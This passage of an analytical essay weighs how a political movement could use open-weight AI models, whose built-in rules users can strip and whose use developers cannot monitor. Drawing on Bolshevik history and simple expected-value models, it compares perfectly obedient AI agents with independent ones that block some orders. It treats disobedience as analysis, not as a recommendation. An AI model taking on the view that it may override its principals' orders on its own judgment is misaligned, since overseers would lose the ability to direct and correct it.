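A movement could avoid depending on a provider by using an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numerical values that make it work. Anyone with suitable computers can run and modify such a model. The developer cannot close a user's account or monitor how the model is used, and the user can remove any rules built into it.

Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, but the gap has not been large. The research organisation Epoch AI put it at about a year in 2024. In October 2025, with a different measure, it found an average lag of about three months. METR's estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 131 days gives a rough idea of what this means. With a lag of *d* days, an open model could complete tasks about

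2^(−*d*/131)

times as long as those the best closed model could complete. That is 62 percent for a lag of three months and 14 percent for a lag of a year. The calculation assumes that the lag is the same for long tasks as for Epoch's broader measures, which may not be true.

For routine party work, a model that is three months or even a year behind would often be good enough. The lag would matter more in a direct contest, such as hacking, against a government with the latest systems. Epoch's comparison leaves out unreleased models, so the gap between an outside movement and a developer's own staff could be larger than the published figures.

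An open-weight model still needs computers, electricity and someone to maintain it. The police can seize the computers, as they seized secret presses in Lenin's time. A raid might do less lasting damage now, because copying a model is much easier than replacing a press. But running thousands of agents would require equipment that is harder to hide than leaflets.

### Whether perfect obedience would have helped

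Perfectly obedient soldiers and railway workers would have helped the Bolsheviks' enemies first. Without the mutinies of February 1917, the monarchy might well have survived, and Kornilov's forces might have reached Petrograd in August if railway workers had moved the troop trains.

Obedience within the party could also have been disastrous. In September, Lenin's colleagues knew Petrograd's mood better than he did, and Rabinowitch thinks obeying his letters would have led to a worse defeat than the July Days.

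A simple model shows when this kind of disobedience is useful. Suppose a leader's orders are sound with probability *q*. Carrying out a sound order gains 1, carrying out a bad one loses *L*, and ignoring an order gains nothing. The average value of an order given to perfectly obedient followers is

*q* − (1 − *q*)*L*.

Independent followers block a share *d* of the bad orders, but they also block a share *e* of the sound ones. The average value of an order is then

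*q*(1 − *e*) − (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)*L*.

The table assumes that 80 percent of orders are sound, and that independent followers block half of the bad orders and a fifth of the sound ones.

| Loss from a bad order (*L*) | Obedient followers | Independent followers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 10 | −1.20 | −0.36 |

Obedience is better only if a bad order does less than 1.6 times as much harm as a sound order does good. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why obedience suits routine work, where mistakes do little harm, better than a decision to start an uprising, since a failed rising in September could have destroyed the party.

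Leaders could ask obedient agents for criticism before giving an order. Agents that had read every district's reports might have told Lenin in September what his colleagues knew. But Lenin also needed his colleagues to carry out the rising, so he had to spend weeks persuading them. By the time they agreed, the transfer order had turned the garrison against Kerensky. If Lenin had commanded agents that could do his colleagues' work, he could have ignored any advice against the rising and gone ahead.

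Many copies of the same model may also provide less useful criticism than the same number of independent advisers. Suppose each of five advisers has a 40 percent chance of missing a fatal flaw in a plan. If they judge independently, the chance that all five miss it is only about 1 percent (0.4⁵). If they are copies with the same blind spot, it is 40 percent. The actual risk is probably somewhere in between, since the agents that checked one another's code for Sumner did find mistakes. But Sumner also had a million automatic checks, and Lenin had nothing comparable for testing whether Petrograd was ready.

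Disobedience also harmed the Bolsheviks. Obedient cadres might have spared the party the July rising, which Lenin had advised against. A leader cannot allow only useful disobedience, because he often will not know whether it is useful until later.

Obedience would have been more valuable to the Bolsheviks after they took power than before. The Red Army lost huge numbers of men to desertion, and the Cheka could not trust ordinary soldiers to act against peasants. Machines that never deserted or sympathised with their targets would have removed a major limit on what the government could do to people. But they would not have protected the government from anyone who had the authority to give them orders. In the Left SR rising, Popov's men followed him against the government they served, and obedient machines under his command would have done the same.
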